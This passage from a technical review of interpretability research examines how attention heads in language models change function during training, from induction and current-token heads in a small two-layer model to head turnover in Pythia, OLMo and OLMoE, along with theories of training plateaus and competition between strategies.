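$$\chi=-(a-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(w^2)=2(1-a)s^4.$$

With $a=2$, disturbing the weight worsens the prediction of this token more than average, so the susceptibility is negative. With $a=0.5$, the susceptibility is positive even though the weight still helps to predict the token, because it helps less than average. Baker and colleagues also subtract each head's mean before comparing heads, which makes the sign relative to that mean as well.

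Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with the rise in loss after ablation for two heads and two datasets, and found almost no correlation. They also found no simple relation between a head's susceptibility for a token and its direct effect on that token's logit. A head with a negative susceptibility for a token therefore need not raise that token's logit directly. The head may matter because a later head uses its output.

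### The case for including 0:5 in the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues measured every head's susceptibility for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, using the model at the end of training. For each layer, they then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads whose susceptibilities vary together most strongly.

In both layers, the strongest component is similar across heads, and it accounts for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. Some of this similarity may come from the estimator. One of the averages it uses comes from samples in which all of the model's weights vary, not just the head's. That average is the same for every head, so it gives all the heads a common pattern across tokens.

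The next component separates the heads more usefully. It has positive weights on heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in the first layer and on the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 in the second, and negative weights on all the others. Across tokens, it contrasts induction patterns with word endings. Compared with the other heads in their layer, the five heads with positive weights matter more for induction patterns and less for word endings.

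This component accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, but it doesn't look like noise. Baker and colleagues found the corresponding heads in three more training runs, and the results for the original run changed little across ten fresh samples of tokens.

The result for the previous-token heads fits a move away from n-grams. Many of the n-grams this model learns early are spellings, so heads that specialise in n-grams should matter for word endings. By the end of training, heads 0:1 and 0:4 matter relatively little for word endings. But the analysis covers only the final checkpoint, so it can't by itself show that these heads once mattered more.

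The previous-token heads also contribute to more than induction. On computer code, head 0:1 has an unusually negative susceptibility. Baker and colleagues traced part of the difference between 0:1 and 0:0 to single spaces, for which the average susceptibility was −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. Code contains many spaces, so a modest difference on each one adds up.

The grouping suggests that head 0:5 plays a role in induction but doesn't establish it. All three first-layer heads in the group attend by position, which might make their responses similar even if only two of them provide input to the induction heads. The contrast between induction patterns and word endings makes a role in induction more plausible, but the method gives every head's values the same spread before comparing them, so a head could share the pattern while contributing very little to it.

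*Embryology of a Language Model* repeats the analysis with all sixteen heads together. The second component is then broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. Heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 have the largest weights in the first layer, and the induction heads have the least negative weights in the second. These five heads still stand out from the others in their layers, but they no longer share a sign. The same pattern appears in the other three runs.

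Another analysis by Baker and colleagues separates 0:5 from the induction heads. It uses each head's susceptibility to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints to find components across the entire training run. The second component mainly contrasts 0:1 with the second-layer multigram heads. In the third, which explains 1.63% of the variance, 0:5 and 0:0 have strong positive weights and both induction heads have strong negative ones. This is consistent with the earlier result because the analysis includes thousands of steps before the induction circuit existed. Still, 0:5 does not develop alongside the induction heads in any simple way.

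*Embryology of a Language Model* nonetheless defines the induction circuit to include the current-token head, 0:5. The name is fine for a group of heads that respond alike. But when "circuit" is applied to the previous-token heads, it means that the induction heads use what those heads write, and the definition doesn't establish this for 0:5.

The timing is compatible with 0:5 having a real role. Average susceptibilities for induction patterns stay small and negative until about step 2,000, then rise slowly, then quickly from sometime before step 10,000. Among induction tokens, the share of variance along the second component grows from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. This period covers nearly all of LM4, when ablating 0:5 harms performance most. But much of the network was changing at the time, including the connections between 0:5 and the multigram heads, so the overlap in timing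 is not strong evidence.

### Head types in other training runs

Wang and colleagues found the same types of head in their three additional runs:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Head numbers don't correspond across runs, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. It is a coincidence that head 0:6 is the current-token head in two runs.

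The counts are more interesting. Each run has exactly one current-token head. Suppose that each of the eight first-layer heads became one independently with probability 1/8, which is the probability most favourable to this outcome. The chance of getting exactly one in all four runs would be

$$\left[\left(\tfrac78\right)^7\right]^4\approx0.024.$$

So the model apparently benefits from one current-token head but little from a second. Every run also has as many previous-token heads as induction heads, although four runs are too few to conclude much from this.

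The current-token and previous-token heads can be hard to tell apart by their refined LLC curves. When Wang and colleagues divided the original run's first-layer heads into two clusters, one contained the current-token head, both previous-token heads and the multigram head 0:0, and the other contained the remaining multigram heads. With three clusters, either 0:5 or 0:0 split off, depending on the algorithm.

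The team applied the original run's clusters to the new runs using a method that compares the shapes of curves and ignores differences in height. The exceptions were all previous-token or current-token heads. In run 3, no choice of clusters separated the current-token head from the others. In run 2, a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token type. The paper lists only one previous-token head for that run, so either the method failed to identify any previous-token heads there or the list is incomplete.

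Heads that attend by position also appear outside language. In the small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on linear regression, the attention of several heads gradually concentrated on particular positions and depended less and less on the input. One was a previous-token head, and other runs of that model produced heads that attend to the current token.

The published comparison between language model runs covers head types, refined LLC curves and susceptibilities. Only the original run was used to show that ablating head 0:5 becomes more harmful and then less so during training, and that the head's composition scores briefly jump. Repeating those two measurements on heads 0:6, 0:2 and 0:6, one from each of the other runs, would show whether current-token heads usually have this history.

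## Why training moves a head from one function to another

These measurements show when heads changed in one small model, but not why training changed them. The cause is hard to find using natural text because nobody can list all the ways a model might predict it. On an artificial task, researchers choose the rule that generates the data, so they can write down the best possible prediction and the simpler ones a model might make before learning to make it.

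Work on such tasks has produced four explanations. Training may nearly stall at a simple solution, and heads change roles when progress resumes. A simple solution may delay a better one. The balance between accuracy and complexity may shift during training. Two solutions may share some parts of the network while competing for others. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same head.

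### Plateaus at simple solutions

Gradient descent updates the weights using the gradient, the slope of the loss. Where the gradient is zero, the weights don't change, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) showed that the gradient is nearly zero at some simple solutions.

In their task, every sequence comes from its own randomly drawn table of n-gram probabilities. The model can't store the table in its weights, so it has to estimate the probabilities by counting what has happened in the sequence so far. Suppose that the sequence is

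> A B C D B E A B

and the model has to predict the next token. It could count in several ways:

- A trigram estimator looks for earlier places where A B occurred. C followed, so it predicts C.
- A bigram estimator looks for earlier places where B occurred. C followed once and E once, so each gets a probability of one half.
- A unigram estimator ignores the order and counts every token, which gives B a probability of 3/8.

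Varre and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer on trigram data with five symbols and sequences of 32 tokens. The first layer has two heads, whose attention depends only on position. The second layer has one head, which attends to earlier positions with a matching history and averages the tokens there.

At first, both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. Then both began attending to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram estimator for a long stretch of training. Finally, one head switched from the previous token to the token two positions back, and the model became a trigram estimator.

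The gradient is nearly zero on the bigram plateau because the model's errors cancel. For predictions $p_\theta$ and true probabilities $p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c\big(p_\theta(c)-p(c)\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(c)\Big].$$

Suppose the current token is B, and the token before it is A half the time and D the other half. The true probability that the next token is C is 0.9 after A B and 0.1 after D B. A bigram estimator predicts 0.5 in both cases, so its errors are −0.4 and +0.4. If a small change in the weights affects the log-probability of C equally in both cases, the errors cancel and the change does not reduce the loss.

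To treat the two cases differently, the model would have to distinguish earlier occurrences of B that came after A from those that came after D. The second layer attends to the token after each B, which is two positions after the A or D. Neither first-layer head attends that far back, so almost no small change in the weights can make the distinction.

The softmax also weakens the training signal for positions that a head barely attends to. If a head's attention weight on a position is $a$, raising that position's score increases the weight at a rate of $a(1-a)$. The rate is 0.16 for a weight of 0.2, but only about 0.001 for a weight of 0.001. A head that attends almost entirely to the previous token therefore gets almost no training signal to shift its attention further back.

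Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes as the sequences become infinitely long and the weights infinitely large. Their experiment was far from that limit. With 32-token sequences and five symbols, a bigram estimate is based on about six earlier occurrences, and a trigram estimate on one or two. The plateaus still appeared, but the theorem explains them only approximately. The main proof also uses weights that switch the spare head off, whereas in the experiment both heads attended to the previous token. In an appendix, they give weights for that case and argue from symmetry that the gradient vanishes there too.

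The model probably starts by matching the current token because this requires only one first-layer head. The current token is already in the residual stream, and a previous-token head supplies the token to compare it with. In these data, the token before the current one is just as informative, but matching only that token would require two heads, one that looks one position back and another that looks two back.

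### What separates two identical heads

Two heads with identical weights get the same gradient on every batch, so something has to make them differ before one can change function. Varre and colleagues suggest that the model escapes a plateau through the curvature of the loss or the randomness of training, but random batches can't separate identical heads.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, traced the separation between heads to small differences in their starting weights. They trained one-layer transformers with three heads on sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. These form three groups of four, and the nearest group matters most. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own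 group. When the heads started with identical weights, the model learned only the nearest group.

For a simplified regression version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues proved a limit on how fast the heads can drift apart. If each head starts within $\varepsilon$ of a common starting point, then at time $t$ it is still within

$$\varepsilon e^{ct}\qquad\text{for}\qquad t\le\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2c}$$

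of the path that identical heads would have followed, where $c$ is a constant. Reducing the initial difference from 1/100 to 1/10,000 doubles the time for which this guarantee holds. It doesn't predict when the heads will actually part.

In the idealised version, each of the three heads at first supplies a third of the output that the nearest group requires. When one head moves to another function, the remaining two supply half each, and when a second moves, the last head supplies all of it. The model keeps the pattern throughout, although two of its heads no longer contribute to it. Ablating the last head does more damage after each move, even though the model performs no better on the pattern than before.

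The departing head changes what it writes before it changes where it attends. Its value matrix begins to adapt to the new group while the head still attends to the old one. This adds an unwanted term to the prediction, which the remaining heads learn to cancel until the departing head's attention has moved. Yüksel and colleagues found the same cancellation in a trained transformer. If heads in language models behave this way, dating a change of role from attention patterns alone would place it too late.

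This study also used reference models, much as Wang and colleagues did with their one-layer transformer. These were transformers that could use only the last four, eight or twelve tokens. The full model's predictions approached those of the four-token model, then those of the eight-token model, and moved away from each as the full model learned to use more positions.

Heads don't always start by learning the same pattern, though. In transformers with linear attention, which has no softmax, one head's weights grow at a time while the others stay near zero, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026). Under a simplified form of Muon, a newer optimizer, heads no longer grow one at a time. When Yüksel and colleagues varied the optimizer, they did see heads share a pattern and then separate, but in their own task. Theoretical accounts of plateaus in transformers also tend to need strong assumptions.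 *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) lists diagonal attention matrices and extremely small starting weights as examples.

### A simple solution can delay a better one

Learning a simple solution first may delay a model in learning a better one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, using the bigram version of the in-context task. Each sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. Most of their experiments used two or three symbols and sequences of 100 tokens.

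The best prediction again comes from counting. If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with something after it, and $j$ came next $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

for $k$ symbols, when all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance. With three symbols, if B followed four of seven earlier occurrences of A, the estimate is $5/10$. Edelman and colleagues call a head that produces such estimates a statistical induction head. An ordinary induction head only has to copy a token that followed earlier, but a statistical one has to weigh all the earlier occurrences to get the probabilities right.

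Two-layer attention-only transformers first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted from unigram counts, and finally from bigram counts. The loss dropped quickly to the unigram level, barely fell for a long time, and then dropped again as the first layer learned to attend to the previous token. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the timing varied. In a one-layer transformer, the second drop never happened. With trigram data, training went through four stages, from uniform predictions to trigrams.

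Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram solution was slowing the model down by changing the training data for the two-symbol task. The data ranged from cases where unigram counts were nearly sufficient to cases where they were useless because both symbols were about equally common in the long run. They evaluated every model on the original kind of data. Models that trained with little or no unigram signal learned faster and had no long plateau.

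This supports the idea of a delay, but the change in the data also made the bigram pattern stronger. Depending on the current symbol, the probability of a given next symbol differs by 1/3 on average in the original data and by about 1/2 in the data without a unigram signal. A stronger bigram pattern could speed up learning by itself. A cleaner test would remove the unigram signal while keeping this difference at 1/3.

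Calculations on a smaller model point more specifically to the unigram solution. This model has one weight for each distance the first layer can look back, plus a matrix the second layer uses to match tokens. In the first step of gradient descent, the second layer begins to match identical tokens, but the gradient pushes the first layer most strongly towards the current position, which is what the unigram solution needs. The gradient favours the previous position only in the second step, once the second layer has partly learned to match tokens. On data without a unigram signal, the strong initial push is absent.

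The first layer therefore starts turning into a current-token head before it becomes a previous-token head. The calculations also predict that the first layer should for a time favour looking back any odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in the full transformer too, shortly before the second drop in loss. This is good evidence that the smaller model captures something real, though not everything, since it spends much less time, if any, at the unigram solution than the full transformer does.

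### When accuracy starts to outweigh complexity

The Bayesian trade-off behind the five training stages offers a more general reason for a model to leave a simple solution. The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, roughly $n\ell+\lambda\log n$ for $n$ examples, a loss of $\ell$ and an LLC of $\lambda$. Take a simple solution with a loss of 3.00 and an LLC of 50, and a complex one with a loss of 2.99 and an LLC of 80. They have equal free energy when

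$$0.01\,n=30\log n,$$

which happens near $n=31{,}000$. At 20,000 examples the simple solution's free energy is lower by 97, and at 40,000 the complex solution's is lower by 82. Since the odds between them are the exponential of this difference, the switch is abrupt. The odds go from about 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 for the complex one between roughly 30,500 and 31,500 examples.

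A switch like this can only go from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as measured by the LLC. More data can only shift the balance towards the solution with the lower loss. If that solution also had the lower LLC, it would have been favoured from the start, and there would be no switch.

The fall in the estimated LLC during LM3 therefore doesn't fit the formula. Such a fall is possible when two solutions have nearly equal loss, because the smaller terms that the formula leaves out can then matter. Suppose that two solutions have the same loss, and that one has an LLC lower by 1.57, the size of the fall in LM3, but is worse by 15 in the smaller terms. It takes over at about 14,000 examples, when $1.57\log n$ reaches 15. But the loss in LM3 fell by 0.18, and at 14,000 examples a difference of that size contributes about 2,500, so the smaller terms would have to be huge to offset it.

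Gradient descent might still produce such a fall. Each step can only reach nearby weights, so training may take a long time to find a solution that is both simpler and more accurate. The Bayesian formula does not include this delay.

### A general solution that gives way to memory

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested the trade-off on a problem where they could vary how complex the most accurate solution is. Each sequence has 16 pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y$. The input is a list of eight numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, called the task, stay the same throughout a sequence, and the model has to infer them from the earlier pairs. Each training sequence draws its task from a fixed list of $M$ tasks.

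One solution is ridge regression, which fits the task to the pairs seen so far and shrinks the result towards zero. It works for any task, including new ones. Another solution is to memorise the $M$ training tasks and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs. This is more accurate on the training tasks, but the model has to store more as $M$ grows.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 2.65 million weights for many values of $M$:

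| Number of tasks $M$ | Memorising compared with ridge regression, as expected | Observed training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 6 | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Goes straight to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Lower loss, higher LLC | Approaches ridge regression, then memorises |
| 362 and above | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Approaches ridge regression and stays there |

In the middle range, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose as the model switched from a general method to one that worked only on the tasks in its list. The language model learned in the opposite order, with stored n-grams first and the general induction rule later. The theory allows both because it orders solutions by LLC, not by how general they are.

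The LLC estimates partly confirm the explanation. The estimate for the memorising solution rose with $M$ and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the value of $M$ where ridge regression became a temporary stage. But above $M=32$, the memorising solution's estimate unexpectedly levelled off. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these models had not fully implemented the memorising solution. They could estimate the LLC only for their trained transformers, because the LLC of an ideal predictor depends on the network that implements it.

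The theory is harder to reconcile with the models trained on 362 or more tasks, which kept using ridge regression throughout training. A Bayesian learner should eventually switch to memorising, however small the advantage in loss. These models may have lacked the capacity or training time to switch, or lost the ability to change. Gradient descent may also follow a different rule. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about the cause.

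*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also attributes switches between memorising and general solutions to a trade-off between loss and complexity. It treats the model's predictions as an average of the two solutions, weighted by how probable each one is, so one can gradually replace the other. In both studies the trade-off concerns whole solutions, so it doesn't determine which head will change its function.

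### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced such a switch to particular heads in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. In their model, first-layer heads shifted their attention from the previous token to the current token, while the second layer changed little.

The task uses images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence shows two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image whose label the model has to predict. In training, the third image always belongs to the same class as one of the first two, and every class has a permanent label. The model can succeed in two ways:

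- With in-context learning, it finds the matching image in the sequence and copies the label that came after it.
- With context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), it uses what it has stored about the class to pick out the right label in the sequence, and copies that.

Swapping the two labels in a test sequence distinguishes the two strategies, because in-context learning follows the swapped labels and CIWL follows the permanent ones. A two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer first relied on in-context learning, which CIWL then gradually replaced. Both were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

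Under both strategies, the second-layer heads attend from the last image to a label and copy it. In one, first-layer heads attend to the previous token and store the preceding image at the label's position, so the second layer can match the last image with that earlier one. In the other, first-layer heads attend to their own position and store only information about the label, so the second layer matches the last image with the label itself.

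Singh and colleagues believe that the self-attending heads turn each label into a typical representation of its class, though they could not verify this directly. If they are right, these heads are an example of current-token heads that translate a token into a form a later head can match.

To locate the source of the switch, researchers combined weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, each version behaved much as it had originally, except those from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the model's behaviour hardly changed from then on. These results are strong evidence that the first layer caused the switch.

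The shared second layer also helped in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model got stuck on a long plateau, but one given the second layer from the end of the original run learned quickly. That layer had already been through a period of in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with second layers from a model trained only on CIWL. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once a model had fully learned CIWL, in-context learning no longer appeared, even on data that allowed both. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

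In-context learning thus came sooner when a rival strategy was available, whereas Edelman and colleagues found that the bigram solution came later when the unigram solution was available. The results may differ because learning CIWL produces a second layer that in-context learning can use, while the bigram solution can use neither layer of the unigram solution. The unigram solution needs a first layer that looks at the current position and a second layer that treats all tokens alike.

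Singh and colleagues reproduced the main events with a small mathematical model. It learns four vectors by gradient descent on the loss

$$\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The starred vectors are the targets, and the product $\otimes$ means a strategy works only if all its parts are right. Both strategies need $b$ and $c$, which stand for the second layer. In-context learning also needs $a$, and CIWL also needs $d$. The vector $d$ has 160 entries while the others have 20 each, so it takes longer to learn. The constant $\mu$ makes in-context learning slightly less accurate in the end, and the last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. In simulations, $a$ nearly reaches its target and then returns to zero as $d$ develops.

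The penalty is an assumption, so the equation doesn't explain why the two strategies can't coexist. The first layer has eight heads, so in principle some could attend to the previous token and others to the current token.

The model does predict, however, that the faster strategy will last if $\mu$ is zero. Singh and colleagues removed in-context learning's disadvantage by making the matching image identical to the last image, instead of just from the same class. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers.

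### Evidence from natural text

Of the four explanations, the trade-off between loss and complexity is most directly connected to natural text, because Hoogland and colleagues measured both in their language model. As the theory predicts, loss fell and complexity (the estimated LLC) rose in four of the five stages. This is a weak test, since almost any account in which a model learns more over time predicts the same. Nobody seems to have identified two competing solutions in a language model and compared their free energies.

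There is less evidence about plateaus. The two-layer language model came close to bigram prediction around step 900, but it is unclear whether the gradient became small there. Even if the explanation is right, plateaus may be hard to see in text, because text contains many patterns of similar importance. When Yüksel and colleagues made their three groups of positions more similar in importance, the stages began to merge.

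A sudden drop in loss doesn't show that any one head changed suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, describes controlled experiments in which many heads slowly became more like induction heads and together produced a sharp transition. The review adds that the link between head specialisation and moving from one plateau to the next is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

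Edelman and colleagues did not settle whether simple solutions delay better ones in natural language. They cite *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) as related evidence. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* examines how a bias towards simplicity affects tasks that require syntax in masked language models, which predict hidden words in a text. This evidence makes the idea more plausible for text, but it doesn't show that learning n-grams delays the induction circuit.

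Singh and colleagues demonstrated coopetition only on images. Their weight swaps would be easy to repeat on the language model, because its checkpoints already exist. Researchers could put the second layer from step 50,000 into the model from step 17,000, after the induction circuit had formed but before head 0:5 lost most of its importance. If the combined model predicted text about as well as the original did at step 17,000, the second layer's function would have changed little, and the later role changes would probably have begun in the first layer.

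## Changes of head function in larger language models

Larger models have hundreds of heads instead of sixteen and train for much longer, so a head has more time to change function and more heads are available to replace it. Studies of several open models have found that individual heads often lose a function that the model as a whole keeps. Most of these studies track induction or other ways of using the context, and don't measure how the same heads contributed to n-gram predictions.

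### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In one of their tasks, a sentence describes John and Mary going to a store, then names John again as the person handing over a drink, and breaks off just before the recipient's name. The model should complete it with "Mary". The models solve this in three steps:

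1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads (which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence), detect that "John" is repeated.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while other heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

In the model with 160 million weights, head 4:6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5:9 was the main successor head, a type of head that continues series such as the days of the week. It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11:0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

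To test whether the algorithm changed when the heads did, Tigges and colleagues used path patching at many checkpoints. For each step of the algorithm, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have performed that step. The resulting share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and it didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed. Because the team identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, this shows that the types of head persisted, even if the individual heads of each type changed. How one head comes to replace another remains unexplained.

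Heads also change roles in factual recall. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) traced which of the 1,024 heads in the open model OLMo-7B contributed to the answers in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". The number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423 during training. Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. The last intermediate snapshot came from step 200,000 of about 650,000. Between that snapshot and the final model, the overlap in these heads (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.2, but the comparison spans more than two thirds of training.

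### Which heads do induction, and when

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides the most detailed record of induction heads, covering Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with about seven billion weights, but each token passes through only some of its MLP weights, so about one billion are active at a time.

The test uses 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens, each with some filler, a random pair A B, more filler and a second A. At the second A, Xu measures how much each head attends to several possible targets:

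- the B after the first A (induction)
- the first A itself (duplicate-token)
- the token just before the second A (previous-token)
- the second A itself (self, which this report calls current-token)
- the first token of the sequence.

A head's selectivity is its attention to a target divided by a baseline for other positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its selectivity for B is at least 50.

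The baseline is presumably the head's actual average attention to positions other than the target. If so, a selectivity of 165 means that the head puts about 39% of its attention on the target, 50 means about 16%, and 1 means no preference. The formula in Xu (2026), *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper on the method, instead sets the baseline to the attention each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Selectivity could then never exceed 256, yet some reported values are far higher.

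Xu screened every head at every checkpoint, then compared the first set of induction heads with the final set. The overlap was about a third in all three models. The paper reports the overlaps and final sets, and the other counts below follow from them.

| Model | All heads | First induction heads | Final induction heads | In both sets | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
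| OLMo 1B | 256 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

Changing the threshold to anything from 30 to 100 kept the overlap between 0.2 and 0.5.

In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads lost the pattern. Head 7:15 fell from 165 to 3 and head 6:1 from 156 to 1, while head 9:8 rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia, head 4:4 stayed strong from its first appearance to the end, but head 5:7, which had been almost as strong at 164, fell to around the threshold of 50. Head 7:0 was not an induction head at first but ended at 113.

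OLMo's overlap of a third has a different meaning, because the model started with one induction head and gained two more. Xu reports that no head dropped out, but at least one of the three heads that passed the screen at 23 billion tokens must have dropped out later, because the complete final set of three did not appear until the last checkpoint.

Looking only at the final heads would hide most of this turnover. In every model, about two thirds of them had already appeared within the first 2% of training, which makes the circuit look settled early on. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained models that start shallow and grow by duplicating layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, they report that most of the strong induction heads at the end descend from heads that were already strong early on. The same caution applies here, because they traced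 the final heads backwards, which can't reveal early induction heads that later lost the pattern.

### Attention sinks and duplicate-token heads

Some of the heads that stopped looking like induction heads became attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. By the end of training, between 58% and 81% of all heads in the three models were sinks. The rest of the heads that stopped looking like induction heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it.

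To test whether these heads still mattered, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was B. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Ablated heads | What they had become | At the first induction checkpoint | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early heads that dropped out | Sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | Induction heads | Not reported | −3.8 |
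| OLMoE: early heads that dropped out | Duplicate-token heads and a sink | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: 6:1 alone | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: 10:2 alone | Sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: induction heads that joined late | Induction heads | −1.7 | −4.3 |

In Pythia, the early heads mattered a great deal at first but not at all by the end of training, so other heads had taken over their role. In OLMoE, ablating the early heads still removed most of the model's ability to predict B, even though those heads no longer attended to B.

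Xu attributes the difference to what the heads became. A head that became a sink no longer takes part in the induction circuit, whereas a duplicate-token head still helps by locating the earlier A. OLMoE's head 3:15 supports the claim about duplicate-token heads. It was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never an induction head, yet ablating it at the end of training caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

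A duplicate-token head has no obvious role in the standard induction circuit, because the previous-token head already records A at B's position. But it fits the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, which relies on the position of the first A instead. Three of OLMoE's four final induction heads are in later layers than 6:1, so they could use its output this way. Path patching from 6:1 into those three heads would test this. Alternatively, 6:1 may help by making the model less likely to predict A again.

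The evidence that sinks stop mattering is weaker in OLMoE than in Pythia because it comes from a single head, 10:2, whose selectivity for B was only 59 initially. Nobody has reported the effect of ablating 10:2 alone at that point, so the head may never have mattered much.

The label "sink" also describes only what a head does on these synthetic sequences. A head could attend to the first token because nothing in these sequences is relevant to it, and still be useful on ordinary text.

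### Previous-token and current-token heads

Xu also compared the first and final members of the other classes. The number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink.

Heads that attend to the previous token or the current token changed little in the two dense models, Pythia and OLMo, where fewer than ten heads dropped out of either class. In OLMoE both classes changed more, especially the current-token heads. At a threshold of 50, their number rose from 37 to 44, but 22 of the original 37 dropped out and 29 others joined. The 15 that remained gave the two sets an overlap of 0.23.

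The results for the dense models are closer to those for the two-layer model, whose previous-token heads also kept attending to the previous token. But the screen measures only where heads attend, so it would not detect a change in what they write or in which later heads use that output. The two-layer model's previous-token heads seem to have changed in this way, and the screen would have classified them as stable.

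The strongest previous-token heads matter for induction in the larger models. When Xu ablated the top eight or nine at the end of training, accuracy on the second A fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE. Ablating random heads from the same layers had no such effect in the dense models, but in OLMoE it also reduced accuracy, to 1.3%.

### How reliable the turnover results are

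Each of the three models comes from a single training run. Xu trained a much smaller model from six random seeds on a task that requires recalling a code word, and the most important heads differed from seed to seed. Which heads lose or gain the induction pattern in a model like OLMoE probably also depends on the run.

There are also few checkpoints, and the paper is inconsistent about how many. It reports ten for each model and 30 in all, but lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. A later passage also gives eight for OLMoE, but another cites one at step 600,000 that isn't on the list.

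The "first" induction heads observed in OLMoE may not be the true first ones, because its earliest public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads usually emerge between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, so some heads could have gained and lost the pattern before that checkpoint. The measured overlap therefore compares an early set of induction heads with the final set, and the true first set might differ from both.

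The ablation results come from a task that the models mostly fail. At the end of training, the intact Pythia model predicts B correctly 4.05% of the time and OLMoE 4.80%. The change of 0.3 points for head 10:2 corresponds to about six of the 2,000 sequences. Accuracy must have been higher earlier in training, when ablation removed more than ten points, so the two columns of changes aren't directly comparable. In OLMoE, the loss of 4.0 points at the end of training is about five sixths of the model's accuracy.

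In one of Xu's control tests on Pythia, ablating a random set of heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, though eight other random sets averaged 8.02%. An ablation could therefore change accuracy by removing interference, without removing any part of the induction circuit. For the turnover tests at the end of training, Xu compared each result with four to eight random sets from the same layers, which makes the larger effects fairly convincing. The losses from ablating heads 6:1 and 3:15 were each more than five standard deviations from the average for random heads.

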